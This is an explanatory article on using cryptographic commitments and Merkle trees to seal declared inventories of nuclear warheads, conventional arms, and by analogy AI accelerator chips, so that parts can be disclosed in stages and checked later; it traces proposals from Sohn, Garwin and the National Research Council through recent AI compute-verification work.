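# Cryptographic escrow of declared inventories with staged disclosure

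## Why states withhold inventories and how a sealed declaration works

A cryptographic escrow of a declared inventory lets a state or company commit to a complete list at the start of an agreement while keeping the list secret. The declaring party lists everything the agreement covers, computes a short fingerprint from the list and hands over only the fingerprint. Later it reveals parts of the list, and the inspecting party uses the fingerprint to check that nobody has altered them. Researchers developed the idea for conventional and nuclear arms control between the late 1980s and 2019. It could also be used for declarations of AI accelerators, the specialised chips (such as data-centre GPUs) that companies use to train and run AI models.

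Most arms-control agreements begin with a declaration, which lists the items covered and details such as their identity, type, location and status. The 1991 START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons and the Chemical Weapons Convention both began this way. The first list is the baseline for reductions, since parties that agree to scrap a third of their items need to know how many there were at the start.

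### The disclosure dilemma

Inspectors want the full list early, but for the state that has to write it, a complete inventory of weapons sites is also close to a bombing plan. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) traces a long deadlock over North Korea to this conflict. The United States wanted a correct and complete declaration, and North Korea did not want to supply a target list that the United States would still have if the talks collapsed.

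*Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), a report by a committee of the US National Research Council, describes the general problem as a "chicken-and-egg" dilemma. States need to exchange information before they can build deeper trust, but those exchanges already require deep trust.

One way around this problem is to disclose gradually, starting with a national total and adding detail as relations improve. The committee objected that this builds confidence only at the end, because totals are much easier to falsify than itemised lists. To hide 500 warheads, a government need only change one number in a total, but it would have to leave 500 particular weapons off an itemised list, and an inspector might later find any of them. Delay also means that nobody exchanges or confirms records of what each side builds and dismantles in the meantime. An early detailed declaration,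 by contrast, forces a government to decide whether to tell the whole truth before it knows how the agreement will develop.

In June 1995 the United States gave Russia a draft agreement on a confidential exchange of stockpile data, but Russia declined to discuss it. Another American draft in early 2000 made no more progress. Meanwhile, some official US estimates of the Russian stockpile were uncertain by perhaps plus or minus 5,000 weapons.

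The committee found no persuasive security reason for the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to conceal their totals. It also doubted that disclosing site lists would put the United States or Russia in much danger, since each had probably already found the other's facilities and each kept missile submarines at sea that a first strike could not reliably destroy. The dilemma is therefore sharpest for a state with a small force and no weapons safely out of reach of a first strike, which is roughly North Korea's position.

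### Four levels of detail

How much a declaration reveals depends on how finely it divides the stock. The National Research Council committee distinguished four levels of detail, which the table below shows beside equivalent levels for AI chips. The chip column only adapts the committee's scheme and is not an existing proposal.

| Level | Nuclear weapons | AI chips (by analogy) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National total; numbers assembled and dismantled each year since the first test; plans for the next five years | National total of accelerators, or their combined computing power; yearly additions and retirements; planned purchases |
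| 2 | Totals by weapon type and status, such as deployed, in reserve or retired | Totals by chip model and status, such as running, in storage or awaiting destruction |
| 3 | Name and location of every facility, with site maps and the number of each weapon type there | Name and address of every data centre, with floor plans and the number of each chip model there |
| 4 | Serial number, type, status and current location of each weapon | Serial number, model, status and current location of each chip |

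Level 3 is the first level that gives an inspector a place to visit. At level 4, the inspector can pick one object and ask to see it. The committee thought itemised lists were necessary, though not sufficient, for very deep cuts in the US and Russian arsenals. It did not expect any government to consider exchanging such lists soon.

A draft treaty already applies the fourth level to chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have each party give the coalition's technical body a register of its larger chip clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. The register would give the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. The threshold is low, covering any cluster with more computing capacity than 16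 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre GPUs, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

### Why an AI agreement would want the list, and what owners would rather keep

Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that governments can be confident that no dangerous project is running in secret if they can account for nearly all AI chips and verify that those chips are doing something else. Accounting for the chips requires an inventory, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central tracking of the millions already in use.

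Outsiders can reconstruct part of an inventory. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. It identified the buildings for only 15% of the chips, though it was looking only for large facilities. Drawing on this work in *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect most existing capacity to enter a control regime through declarations that the parties make on joining. Inspectors also need a declaration at a single site, because they can confirm the right chips are in a building only if they have a record of which chips should be there, as Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*.

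Location is the most obvious thing for an owner to keep secret, and attacks in 2026 showed that the risk is real. In October, Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centres belonging to Yandex, the Russian internet company, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. In *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets*, Hall (2026) also reports attacks in the Gulf. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues expect armed forces that regard chips as crucial to their power to refuse to tell a rival where all their chips are.

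However, keeping addresses secret protects some sites much more than others. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s. Harack and colleagues note that the trade-off between transparency and security disappears if a rival's intelligence service already knows everything an inspection could reveal. Declaring the address of a giant campus therefore gives away little, while declaring the address of a military cluster of a few hundred chips in an ordinary office building could expose a site that rivals hadn't found.

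Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy, and these apply to the giant campus too. Avellar and Grunewald explain that exporters of AI chips already file shipment details with the US government, which withholds them from the public for commercial as well as security reasons. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that even basic facts such as location or computing capacity could reveal other strategically sensitive information. The mix of chip models at a site is a clue to what its owner can train there and at what cost. A register that listed each chip's user would amount to a customer list. Two registers filed 90 days apart would show a competitor how fast a company is expanding, and where.

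### Hashes, salts and commitments

The National Research Council committee proposed a solution that resembles a sealed bid. The declaring party writes the level 4 list on the first day, and the inspecting party receives something that commits the declaring party to that list without revealing it.

A sealed declaration relies on a hash, also called a digest, which is a fixed-length fingerprint that a public formula computes from data of any length. SHA-256, a widely used American standard, produces a 256-bit hash. Anyone can compute the hash of a given text in an instant, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from a hash to an unknown text or find two texts with the same hash. According to Philippe and colleagues, a brute-force search on an n-bit hash takes about 2ⁿ attempts to find an input that matches a given hash, and about 2 to the power n/2 to find any two inputs with the same hash.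 For SHA-256, the smaller of these is 2¹²⁸, a number with 39 digits.

Recovering a text from its hash is impractical only if the text is hard to guess, and inventory records are easy to guess. If a record consists of an eight-digit serial number and one of fifty known sites, there are five billion possible records. A rival with one modern GPU could hash all of them in seconds and look for matches. To prevent this, the declaring party hashes the record together with a salt, a long random number that it keeps secret. (The committee called it a nonce.) The rival would then have to guess the salt as well.

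A salted hash is a simple form of cryptographic commitment. Perry (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, defines a commitment by two operations. Commit(m, r) takes a message m and some randomness r and produces a value C, which the committing party publishes. Open(C, m, r) takes C, along with the message and randomness that the party later reveals, and returns true or false. The scheme is *hiding* if nobody can determine m from C. It is *binding* if the committing party cannot find a different message for which Open also returns true.

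### Three records and a root

A Merkle tree lets the declaring party open some records while keeping the others sealed. A single commitment to the whole list would also be binding, but the party could only open it all at once. To build the tree, the party commits to each record separately, and these commitments are the leaves. It then hashes the leaves together in pairs and repeats this with the results until one value, the root, remains.

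As a toy example, let the hash of two numbers a and b be the last four digits of a² + 7b. An owner has three chips with the serial numbers 417, 418 and 562, and draws a random salt for each. Each chip's leaf is the hash with its salt as a and its serial number as b.

| Serial number | Salt | Calculation | Leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 417 | 83 | 6,889 + 2,919 = 9,808 | 9808 |
| 418 | 29 | 841 + 2,926 = 3,767 | 3767 |
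| 562 | 64 | 4,096 + 3,934 = 8,030 | 8030 |

Next the owner joins the first two leaves: 9808² + 7 × 3767 = 96,223,233, which gives 3233. Joining that to the third leaf gives 3233² + 7 × 8030 = 10,508,499, so the root is 8499. The owner hands over this one number and keeps the serial numbers and salts.

Some months later, the inspecting party asks for the second record. The owner reveals the serial number 418, the salt 29 and the two hashes needed to compute the root, 9808 and 8030. The inspector computes 3767 from 418 and 29, combines it with 9808 to get 3233, then combines that with 8030 to get the root, 8499, which confirms that the record was in the list on the first day. This procedure is called an opening, and it discloses neither of the other serial numbers. If the owner had substituted chip 419 with the same salt, the leaf would have been 3774, the next value 3282 and the root 7734,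 and the inspector would have seen the mismatch.

The toy hash also shows what a real one has to prevent. Serial number 434 with salt 27 gives 729 + 3,038 = 3,767, the same leaf as chip 418. A dishonest owner could open the second record as either chip, and the root would match both times. The toy commitment is not binding, because the hash has only 10,000 possible outputs and a short search can find such a match. With SHA-256, the search would take too long to be practical.

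Real hash trees work the same way with longer numbers, and doubling the list adds only about one hash to each opening. A leaf can also cover an area instead of a single item, as in the scheme for North Korea by Philippe and colleagues, where each leaf is a square of the map.

### Unchanged is not the same as true

The word "escrow" can mislead, because this scheme normally has no equivalent of the agent who holds the money in a house sale until both sides have done their part. The declaring party keeps the list and the salts, and the inspecting party keeps the root. With no trustee, there is nobody to bribe or hack, but also nobody who can open the declaration against its owner's will. The National Research Council committee noted that, unlike a sealed bid held by an auctioneer, this envelope opens only with the bidder's cooperation. If the owner refuses or loses the salts, the inspecting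 party holds only a number from which it cannot recover the list.

A successful opening proves that a record has not changed since the day of the commitment, but the record could have been false from the start. Verification specialists ask that a declaration be both *correct*, meaning that every record in it is true, and *complete*, meaning that it leaves out nothing the owner should have declared. The opening above would have succeeded even if chip 418 had never existed or the owner had a fourth, undeclared chip.

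Verifying that a declaration is correct requires an inspection, and inspectors can be deceived. Avellar and Grunewald recount a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. The alleged scheme involved showing inspectors non-working replicas of servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of equipment already shipped illegally to China. A sealed inventory would not have exposed this, since the opened records, the root and the stickers would all have matched. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the equipment runs and examine the labels for signs of tampering.

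Perry suggests a different safeguard for warheads: computing the commitments from the databases that the American and Russian governments keep for their own use. A government that corrupts its own records risks losing track of a nuclear weapon, and foreign intelligence may notice the discrepancies. This is a reasonable argument that the entries will be accurate, but a weaker argument that the declaration will be complete, because a government could keep an accurate internal database and leave some rows out of the version it seals.

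Completeness is the harder property to prove. An owner can prove that a chip exists by showing it, but no single demonstration can prove that a country has no others. Harack and colleagues find this asymmetry throughout verification. The seal fixes the date of the declaration, so once the other side holds the root, the owner cannot add a forgotten chip to the original list after inspectors have come across it. The National Research Council committee concluded that, with itemised inventories in place, a warhead found without a valid serial number or tag is itself prima facie evidence of a violation.

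## Sealing an inventory record by record

The first designs for sealing an inventory used paper envelopes and were meant for inventories of tanks. In 1989 NATO and the Warsaw Pact began the Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) talks to limit tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and helicopters. Fetter and Thomas Garwin (1990), in *Tags*, put the total at more than 140,000 items in 21 countries, too many for human inspectors alone to monitor without great difficulty and expense.

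### Envelopes for battalions

Klaus Jacob presented his "envelope scheme" in November 1988 and published it in a chapter of Altmann and Rotblat's *Verification of Arms Reductions* (1989). The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Verification of Conventional Arms Control in Europe* (1990) also devotes a chapter to it. The scheme was meant to keep data exchange to a minimum, according to *Two techniques for verifying conventional reductions* (*Arms Control Today*, 1989).

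*Verification of Limits on Conventional Forces in Europe (CFE)* (1990), by the IBM physicist Richard Garwin, briefly describes how the sealed envelopes worked. Each contained one battalion's table of organisation and equipment, which lists what the unit is supposed to have. The inspecting side selected a battalion, opened its envelope and compared the list with what was on the ground. The other battalions' lists stayed sealed.

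Garwin does not specify who kept the envelopes until then, and no choice is good with paper. The inspecting side could steam them open, and the declaring side could slip in a corrected list as soon as it learned which battalion the inspectors wanted to see. A neutral custodian would avoid both problems only if both alliances trusted it.

### A daily encrypted table

Garwin wrote his 1990 paper for a meeting between Britain's Royal Society and the US National Academy of Sciences' Committee on International Security and Arms Control, which published the National Research Council report 15 years later. He kept Jacob's procedure but replaced the envelope with an encrypted file.

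He had already ruled out counting everything. A complete census would bring both armies to a standstill, and a scheduled one would show only that they complied on that day. During the Vietnam War, some limits on American forces in Southeast Asia applied at the end of each month, and personnel commonly flew out of the theatre to stay within them.

Under Garwin's scheme, each battalion would send its headquarters an encrypted table every day, and the other side would receive a copy. Each line would describe one weapon and give the number on its tag. Inspectors would pick a battalion, or pick a point on the map and ask which battalion was responsible for it. The declaring party would then have to identify the neighbouring battalions, state the boundaries and admit any overlaps, so it could not easily pass off a surplus tank as a neighbour's. The inspecting party would see the battalion's list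 in plain text only after these disclosures. Each battalion and each line could have its own key, so opening one would not help anyone read the rest.

With ordinary encryption, the other side would still have held the whole inventory in a form that anyone with the keys could read. Garwin proposed shortening the ciphertext, the scrambled text that encryption produces. The declaring party would encrypt each line together with some standard text, delete every second character of the result and hand over the rest. The remainder is too short to decrypt into the original line, but the inspecting party can still use it to check a line that the declaring party reveals. The inspecting party encrypts the revealed line with the revealed key, deletes the same characters and checks that the result matches the remainder.

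This is effectively a commitment, with the key serving as a salt. The key has to stay secret for as long as the line does, because the records are so predictable that someone with the key could encrypt every plausible combination of tag number and location, delete the same characters and look for a match. Garwin's view that the information would be safe even if the key got out is therefore too strong.

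The data would have fitted on a personal computer of the time. Garwin assumed 60,000 items on each side at about 100 bytes each, or 6 megabytes a day. Sending this over a slow data link, which he assumed would carry 200 bytes per second, would take a little over eight hours. His illustrative limits left out artillery, and the treaty's final ceilings were higher, at 157,600 items for the two sides together in the text published by Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO (1993). That comes to about 8 megabytes a day for each side.

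The scheme depended on numbered tags. If a battalion declared 200 untagged tanks, inspectors would have to find 200 before they had any hint of a violation. If every tank had its own number, the first one whose number was missing from the table would be a violation. Garwin calculated that checking 23 items found at random would be enough for a useful test. Fetter and his co-author wrote that tags turn a numerical limit into a ban on untagged items.

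### Why digests replaced ciphertext

By 2001 Garwin was applying the idea to nuclear warheads. In *Technologies and Procedures to Verify Warhead Status and Dismantlement* (Garwin, 2001), he reports that very few decision-makers would consider exchanging complete lists of identities and locations, even encrypted ones, because they kept worrying that an adversary who had the tables might somehow learn their contents.

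Garwin considered the encryption secure because each line would have its own 168-bit key, but the officials' concern was reasonable. An adversary can store ciphertext for decades while waiting for a stolen key or a better method of attack. DES, the standard American cipher when Garwin wrote his first paper, had 56-bit keys, and in 1998 a purpose-built machine recovered one in less than three days.

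He therefore proposed handing over only a digest of each line, computed with SHA-1, then the American standard hash (researchers have since broken it). A SHA-1 digest is 20 bytes, so the table for 60,000 items would shrink from 6 megabytes to 1.2. In his view, the inspecting party would lose nothing by accepting digests, because the owner could have refused to decrypt a line anyway.

However, the digests Garwin describes are unsalted. Each line carried a date and a precise time, but a rival can guess those along with the rest of a short, predictable record. His assurance that an owner need not worry about handing over digests was therefore wrong for such records.

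The National Research Council committee closed this gap in 2005 by adding a large field of random characters to each record. It described two versions of a sealed table, one with encrypted records and one with digests. The first two rows of this comparison come from the committee's account, and the rest follow from how the two techniques work.

| | Encrypted records | Digests |
|---|---|---|
| What the inspecting party holds | The whole of every record, in unreadable form | A short fingerprint of every record |
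| What opens a record | That record's key | The record itself, including its random field |
| What the declaring party has to keep | The keys | Every record, exact to the last character |
| Who suffers if the algorithm fails | Mainly the declaring party, whose secrets become readable | Mainly the inspecting party, which might accept an altered record |

The last row shows why an owner would prefer digests. A digest of a record with a long random field contains too little information for anyone to reconstruct the record, however good their methods become. However, the owner has to keep records more carefully, because changing a single character of a record leaves them unable to open that entry.

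### From the line to the object, and back

Garwin's 2001 paper describes two checks, and a sealed table needs both of them.

One check starts from a warhead that inspectors find at a place of their choice. The declaring party must produce the matching inventory line, and the inspecting party hashes it and looks for the result in its table of digests. The line reveals almost nothing new, since it gives only the tag number, the location, and perhaps the warhead's serial number, all of which the inspectors can already see. If the declaring party cannot produce a line, the warhead is undeclared.

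In the other check, the inspecting party picks a digest from the table at random, and the declaring party reveals the corresponding line and keeps that weapon in place until inspectors arrive. If they find no weapon there, the record is false. This check discloses more than the first, because it gives away the location of a weapon that the inspectors had not found for themselves.

It also gives a cheating owner time to move a weapon to the declared spot before anyone arrives. Garwin suggested keeping a device at each storage site, which staff could set up within minutes of the request. The device would rest an arm on the warhead, and its sealed sensors would show whether anyone had since moved either one. A tag that reported its identity and position remotely could make the visit unnecessary.

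The National Research Council committee adapted the checks to storage bunkers. When inspectors choose a site, all movement of weapons there stops and the bunker doors stay shut. The inspectors then pick a bunker, receive its records, check them against the digests and match each weapon inside to a record. Alternatively, they can draw digests at random from the site's list and ask to see the corresponding weapons.

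These two procedures catch different kinds of cheating. Suppose the table has ten records for a bunker and the owner has removed one of the weapons. Inspectors who start at the bunker find nine weapons, and the owner gives them nine matching records. The tenth digest is still in the table, but a digest doesn't show which bunker it belongs to. The inspectors would discover the loss only if they drew that digest or already had a separate count for the bunker. Drawing digests at random, however, can never lead them to a weapon that has no record.

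Both checks match objects with records, but neither proves that an object is a real warhead. Garwin proposed using a digest for this too. Inspectors would compare the object's radiation with a template, a detailed measurement of a genuine warhead of the same type. The two sides would prepare the template together. Because it would reveal design secrets, the declaring party would keep it, and the inspecting party would hold only its digest, which would later show whether anybody had altered the template.

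### Dummy records

A table with one digest per weapon immediately reveals how many weapons there are. The National Research Council committee accepted this as the normal case, and suggested a separate file for each site or weapon type if the parties wanted to reveal those subtotals too. To hide the total at first, the declaring party could add many dummy records containing only random characters.

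Unlimited padding makes the limit very hard to check, though. If a treaty allows 3,000 warheads and a compliant state hands over 5,000 digests, at least 2,000 of them are dummies. But a state with 3,500 warheads could also hand over 5,000 digests by listing every warhead honestly and adding 1,500 dummies. Every warhead that inspectors found would have a record, and every record they drew would lead to a warhead or open as a dummy. Both checks would succeed every time, even though the state was 500 warheads over the limit.

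The inspecting party could try to estimate the proportion of dummies from a random sample. A sample of 20 records would contain, on average, 12 real ones for a state with exactly 3,000 warheads and 14 for the violator, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Telling the two apart would take a much larger sample, and each real record in it would reveal a weapon's location, so the owner would lose more secrecy than the padding had saved.

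Dummies can also hide duplicates. An owner could seal two records for the same warhead, each placing it at a different base, and open whichever suited the inspection. The extra record would raise the declared total in an unpadded table, but in a padded one it looks like any other digest, and only a draw that selected the false record would expose the fraud.

In 2001, Garwin suggested using dummies only to fill the unused lines of a state that did not want its full allowance of warheads. Under a 3,000-warhead limit, every state could hand over exactly 3,000 digests. The inspecting party would not learn whether a state had 1,800 warheads or 2,900, but any warhead beyond the 3,000th would have no line, so an inspector who found one could show that it was undeclared.

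Even this arrangement fails if the agreement requires percentage cuts. A state with 2,000 real records and 1,000 dummies could retire all the dummies and claim a one-third cut without dismantling anything. The parties would have to open the retired records and count only the real ones, or disclose the true total before the cuts began.

Garwin's dummies had another weakness, because he relied on the date and time to keep their encrypted versions from looking identical. If a dummy were hashed without a salt and contained only standard filler and a time to the second, a rival could identify it with at most 86,400 guesses for each possible date, then subtract the dummies to recover the total. The committee's random field prevents this too, so the dummies in a padded table need one as much as the real records do.

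Owners of AI chips would have similar reasons to pad, because their totals are commercially sensitive. Nobody has published a design for padding a chip register, but Garwin's version would be the easiest to adapt. An owner licensed to hold 50,000 accelerators would always hand over 50,000 digests, which would hide its spare capacity from competitors without loosening the limit.

### Warheads without tags

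Garwin's checks rely on a tag that nobody can move from one weapon to another. But DeLand, Glaser and colleagues (2017) warn in *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions* that host states may not accept standard tags on nuclear warheads because of concerns about safety and intrusiveness.

In *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, Glaser and Philippe (2017) proposed using the sealed records in place of tags. The host would reveal selected entries when needed, and inspectors would check that the weapons at a site matched its entries. Inspectors could then confirm that an agreement's upper limit on warheads was being met without anyone attaching anything to a weapon.

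This gives up one advantage of tags, which is that a single unlisted object proves a violation. Without tags, inspectors generally have to count everything at the site and compare totals, which is the problem Garwin had with his 200 tanks. Counting is manageable in a bunker that holds ten warheads, but much less so across a battalion's area. The host also has to stop moving weapons between sites during the inspection. Otherwise inspectors could count the same ten warheads in one bunker on Monday and in another on Thursday.

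Glaser and Philippe also wanted states to seal their records early, so that they could later document each warhead's history, or provenance. Suppose a state seals records in 2030 and 2033 that place a warhead with a particular serial number first at one base and then at another. When the warhead reaches a dismantlement plant in 2036, the state opens both records to show where it has been, a history that a decoy built in 2035 would lack.

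Inspectors need this kind of evidence most at dismantlement, because a state that gets credit for destroying warheads has a reason to hand over fakes. *Monitoring Regimes & Technologies for All-Warhead Agreements* (Glaser, 2020), a set of lecture slides, notes that under the least intrusive kind of inspection the host can declare more warheads than it has, because nobody identifies individual items. Serial numbers make that harder. Inspectors can use them to establish where an object came from, but not that it is a genuine warhead.

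A sealed history is still only the owner's account. A government that planned far enough ahead could seal a false history for a decoy in 2030. A sealed history is stronger evidence if inspectors happened to see the object at one of the bases it lists, or if intelligence from the time agrees with the opened records.

The opportunity to collect such histories is shrinking. According to Glaser, almost 90% of all nuclear weapons ever made no longer exist, and outsiders have not verified their dismantlement. He urged nuclear-armed states to start documenting dismantlements in ways that future inspectors would find credible.

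### What governments did instead

No government is known to have adopted any of these designs. In the CFE talks, the two alliances were willing to exchange openly the information that Jacob's envelopes would have protected. In the autumn of 1989, both proposed giving the exact peacetime location of military units and the number of tanks, aircraft and other weapons each one held. The treaty provided for an annual exchange of data, which inspectors checked on site, and it led to the destruction of about 58,000 weapons systems.

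With nuclear warheads, governments were much less willing, and a better seal would have met only some of their objections. Digests address the fear Garwin encountered, that a table might leak. Russia's objection to the American draft of 1995 seems to have been broader. According to the National Research Council committee, James Goodby, who led the American side of the joint working group, recalled that some Russian members appeared to find the scope of the exchange far beyond anything they would consider. Under that draft, each side would have shared national totals and production histories. A government unwilling to share those has little reason to seal a list of every weapon, since the other side will eventually ask it to open some entries.

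Garwin had suggested a smaller first step, in which states would exchange digests before they agreed to reveal anything. They would benefit anyway from the accurate internal records this required. The step would have demanded little of them, but in 2017 Glaser and Philippe still found most states unwilling to make even baseline declarations of their warheads.

The idea was still at the research stage in 2025. Perry's protocol for tracking warheads is an academic proposal. He notes that arms control treaties have left non-strategic warheads, broadly the shorter-range ones, outside formal verification. UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes how a state could, without a treaty partner, announce a limit on its deployed silo-based missiles and seal a declaration about its silos. Public random numbers would then determine which silos it had to show to satellites as empty.

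## Sealing a territory zone by zone

Around 1960, decades before Jacob proposed his envelopes, arms-control specialists tried to make inspection keep pace with disarmament by dividing territory into zones. *Compendium of Arms Control Verification Proposals* (Crawford, Cleminson and colleagues, 1982) describes the dispute behind these plans. Some governments objected that checking all declared weapons before any disarmament would be legalised espionage and might invite an attack. Others disliked proposals to cut forces first and verify the starting numbers later.

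### Letting the other side choose

Louis Sohn, a law professor at Harvard, proposed opening a country to inspectors one zone at a time. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Sohn Discusses Arms Control*, he suggested that each country spread its arms over ten equal territories and let the other country choose one for total disarmament. Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer who advised the White House on science, took up the idea in *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of Daedalus. In his account, inspectors would begin by unpredictably choosing a fraction of the country to search, and by the end they would have searched all of it.

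The choice was meant to deter cheating everywhere, even though inspectors would enter only one zone, because a government that hid missiles could not know which zone to clear out. Sohn also expected governments to spread their forces evenly, because a government that concentrated them might lose most in the first draw.

Sohn varied how much a country had to declare in advance. In one version, summarised by Crawford and colleagues, the country gave regional totals at the start and a detailed list for a region only after the other side had picked it. Another version needed no inventory. Inspectors sealed the borders of the chosen zone, the country removed its weapons, and the inspectors went in to check that none remained. In a third, the country had perhaps a month to destroy everything above an agreed number in the zone before inspectors came to count. The other side would not learn how many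 weapons had been there before, so a weaker state could hide its inferiority.

*The Foster Panel Plan for General and Complete Disarmament*, a similar US State Department plan dated November 1961, would have divided every NATO and Warsaw Pact country into 12 zones. Each country would declare how many bombers and missiles of each type were in each zone, but would reveal their locations only after the opposing alliance had chosen that zone. Three zones would open in each two-year stage, so the process would take eight years. If the choices were unpredictable and the weapons were not moved, a government hiding missiles in one zone would face a one-in-four chance of having that zone opened in the first two years, and the zone would certainly be opened by the end of the eighth.

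In April 1962 the United States presented a treaty outline with the same features at the Geneva disarmament talks. *Blueprint for the Peace Race* (US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, 1962) reproduces the outline. Each zone would stay open to inspectors after its first inspection, because otherwise a government could move hidden weapons into it as soon as they left.

Under both American plans, a government would write down exact locations only after it knew where the inspectors were going. The zone totals would limit what it could change, but over eight years it could learn what inspectors tended to find and leave out whatever they were likely to miss.

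### Traffic between zones

Zonal inspection works only if weapons stay in a zone once the other side has picked it. Sohn wanted teams on every border between zones, and at the main roads, railways and airfields, before the other side chose. Afterwards, the teams around the chosen zone would stay in place and the others would help search it.

The Inspection Study Group, a US interagency panel, examined this arrangement and reported to the White House in August 1962. It found that policing every zone boundary in a country would take too many inspectors to be practical. Even in the system the group outlined, transport checks needed by far the most inspectors and accounted for most of the personnel costs.

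The group suggested sealing off only the chosen zone. Planning ahead could shorten the time between the announcement and the inspectors' arrival, and banning traffic out of the zone for even a few hours, with checks from the air, would help. All the inspectors would go to the border first and take up their regular duties later. The group still expected to need a substantial number of inspectors, and it made equipment that could reduce that number a research priority.

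The group also worried about gerrymandering. A government that drew its own zones could, for instance, run a boundary beside a missile depot and move the missiles out of the zone within minutes. The group wanted agreed criteria for designing zones. It also wanted declarations to define locations by name and geographic coordinates, because the Soviet Union had evaded the purpose of earlier declarations to international bodies by using its own special designations for equipment.

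Governments never carried out zonal inspection on this scale. Crawford and colleagues judged it a serious attempt to deal with mutual suspicion, but perhaps too complex for anyone to adopt enthusiastically.

### A leaf for every point on the map

Philippe and colleagues' scheme for North Korea replaces a dozen large zones with a fine grid of latitude and longitude. Neither side can draw the grid's boundaries to its own advantage, and North Korea fixes its declaration for every cell on the first day.

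The grid is a rectangle from 37.5° to 43.5° north and from 124° to 131° east. Philippe and colleagues space its points one minute (a sixtieth of a degree) apart because existing arms-control agreements use that precision when parties exchange coordinates. The grid therefore has 420 points east to west and 360 north to south, or 151,200 in total. Each point stands for a cell of about 1.4 by 1.9 kilometres. Based on area, about 45,000 of these cells are in North Korea, and the rest cover sea and parts of neighbouring countries.

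Every point has its own leaf in a Merkle tree, even where there is nothing to declare. Philippe and colleagues expected North Korea to have between 100 and 200 sites, so fewer than one leaf in 700 would describe a site. Each of the others would contain a commitment to the statement that there is no site at that point.

North Korea would publish only the root, a 256-bit value that its diplomats could bring to the talks as 64 characters on a sheet of paper. The root does not reveal the number of sites, because the tree has the same number of leaves for 50 sites as for 500. Empty cells hide the total just as dummy records do in a padded table, and with either method inspectors cannot check a numerical limit while the total is hidden. This matters less for North Korea, because the plan is to open every site eventually and there is no limit to enforce.

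A laptop can easily compute a tree of this size. Spacing the points one second of arc apart, about 30 metres from north to south, would produce 544 million leaves, which is still feasible but unwieldy. For grids too large to be practical, Philippe and colleagues point to other cryptographic structures that do not require the state to store data for every empty point.

### From a coordinate to a path

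A leaf's position in the tree encodes its position on the map, counting from the north-west corner of the grid. An example location is Yongbyon, North Korea's best-known nuclear complex, near 39°48′ north and 125°45′ east.

| Direction | Distance from the corner in minutes | In binary, with nine digits |
|---|---|---|
| East | 125°45′ − 124°00′ = 105 | 001101001 |
| South | 43°30′ − 39°48′ = 222 | 011011110 |

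The two binary numbers are joined to form the 18-digit key 001101001011011110. The key gives directions from the root to the leaf, with 0 meaning left and 1 meaning right at each fork. Eighteen forks lead to 262,144 leaves, about 111,000 more than the grid needs. The parties can fill the spare leaves with an agreed constant.

To open the Yongbyon cell, North Korea would send the items in this table. The sizes assume 256-bit hashes and random numbers.

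| Item | Size |
|---|---|
| The state's own random number (the salt) | 32 bytes |
| A random number that an outside party supplied earlier | 32 bytes |
| The type of site, its coordinates and its status | About 100 bytes |
| The hash of a second record, which stays sealed | 32 bytes |
| One hash for each of the 18 forks on the path | 576 bytes |

The inspector hashes the first four items together to get the leaf. The last digit of the key is 0, so the inspector puts the leaf on the left and the first supplied hash on the right, and hashes the two together. The digit before that is 1, so the result goes on the right of the next supplied hash. After 18 such steps the inspector should arrive at the published root.

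The state can also open a whole zone at once, much as Sohn wanted. All keys that begin with 00 belong to the westernmost strip of the grid, from 124°00′ to 126°07′ east. To open the strip, the state reveals every record in it, plus only two hashes that stand for the rest of the map. Because the key gives the eastward distance first, large branches of the tree cover long north–south strips. To get compact blocks instead, the parties could alternate the digits of the two numbers when building the key.

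### Two layers in one record

Philippe and colleagues divide the information about each site into an outer and an inner record. The outer record gives the type of site, its coordinates and whether it is active, along with the hash of the inner record. The inner record lists what is there, which in their example of a storage site includes the number of warheads and missiles, the amounts of uranium and plutonium, and the isotopic composition of both.

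When the state opens the outer record, inspectors learn that the cell contains a weapons store but not what is in it. The state can reveal the inventory later, for example just before an inspection. By then it cannot adjust the numbers to match what inspectors are likely to see, because the leaf has included the hash of the inner record from the start.

The inner record needs its own salt. Opening the outer record gives inspectors the hash of the inventory, and without a salt they could find the numbers by trying every plausible combination.

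A declaration of AI chips could use the same division, although this is an adaptation, not an existing proposal. The outer record would identify a data centre and give its operating status. The inner record would give the number of accelerators of each model, and perhaps the root of another tree containing their serial numbers.

### Showing when the state sealed the list

The second random number in the outer record comes from an outside party, such as the inspectors. Philippe and colleagues include it to guarantee that the state produced the commitment after the outside party generated the number.

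Suppose the inspectors hand over their number on 1 March and receive the root on 8 March. When North Korea later opens a leaf containing that number, the inspectors know that it computed the leaf between those two dates, because it did not have the number before 1 March and could not have changed the leaf after 8 March without changing the root. Neither side needs to trust the other's random number. North Korea's own salt keeps the record secret even though the inspectors know their number.

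This stops a state from submitting a root that it prepared long before the talks. It also makes advance work on a forgery less useful. A state that had spent years looking for two records with the same hash would have to start again once it received a number that both records had to contain.

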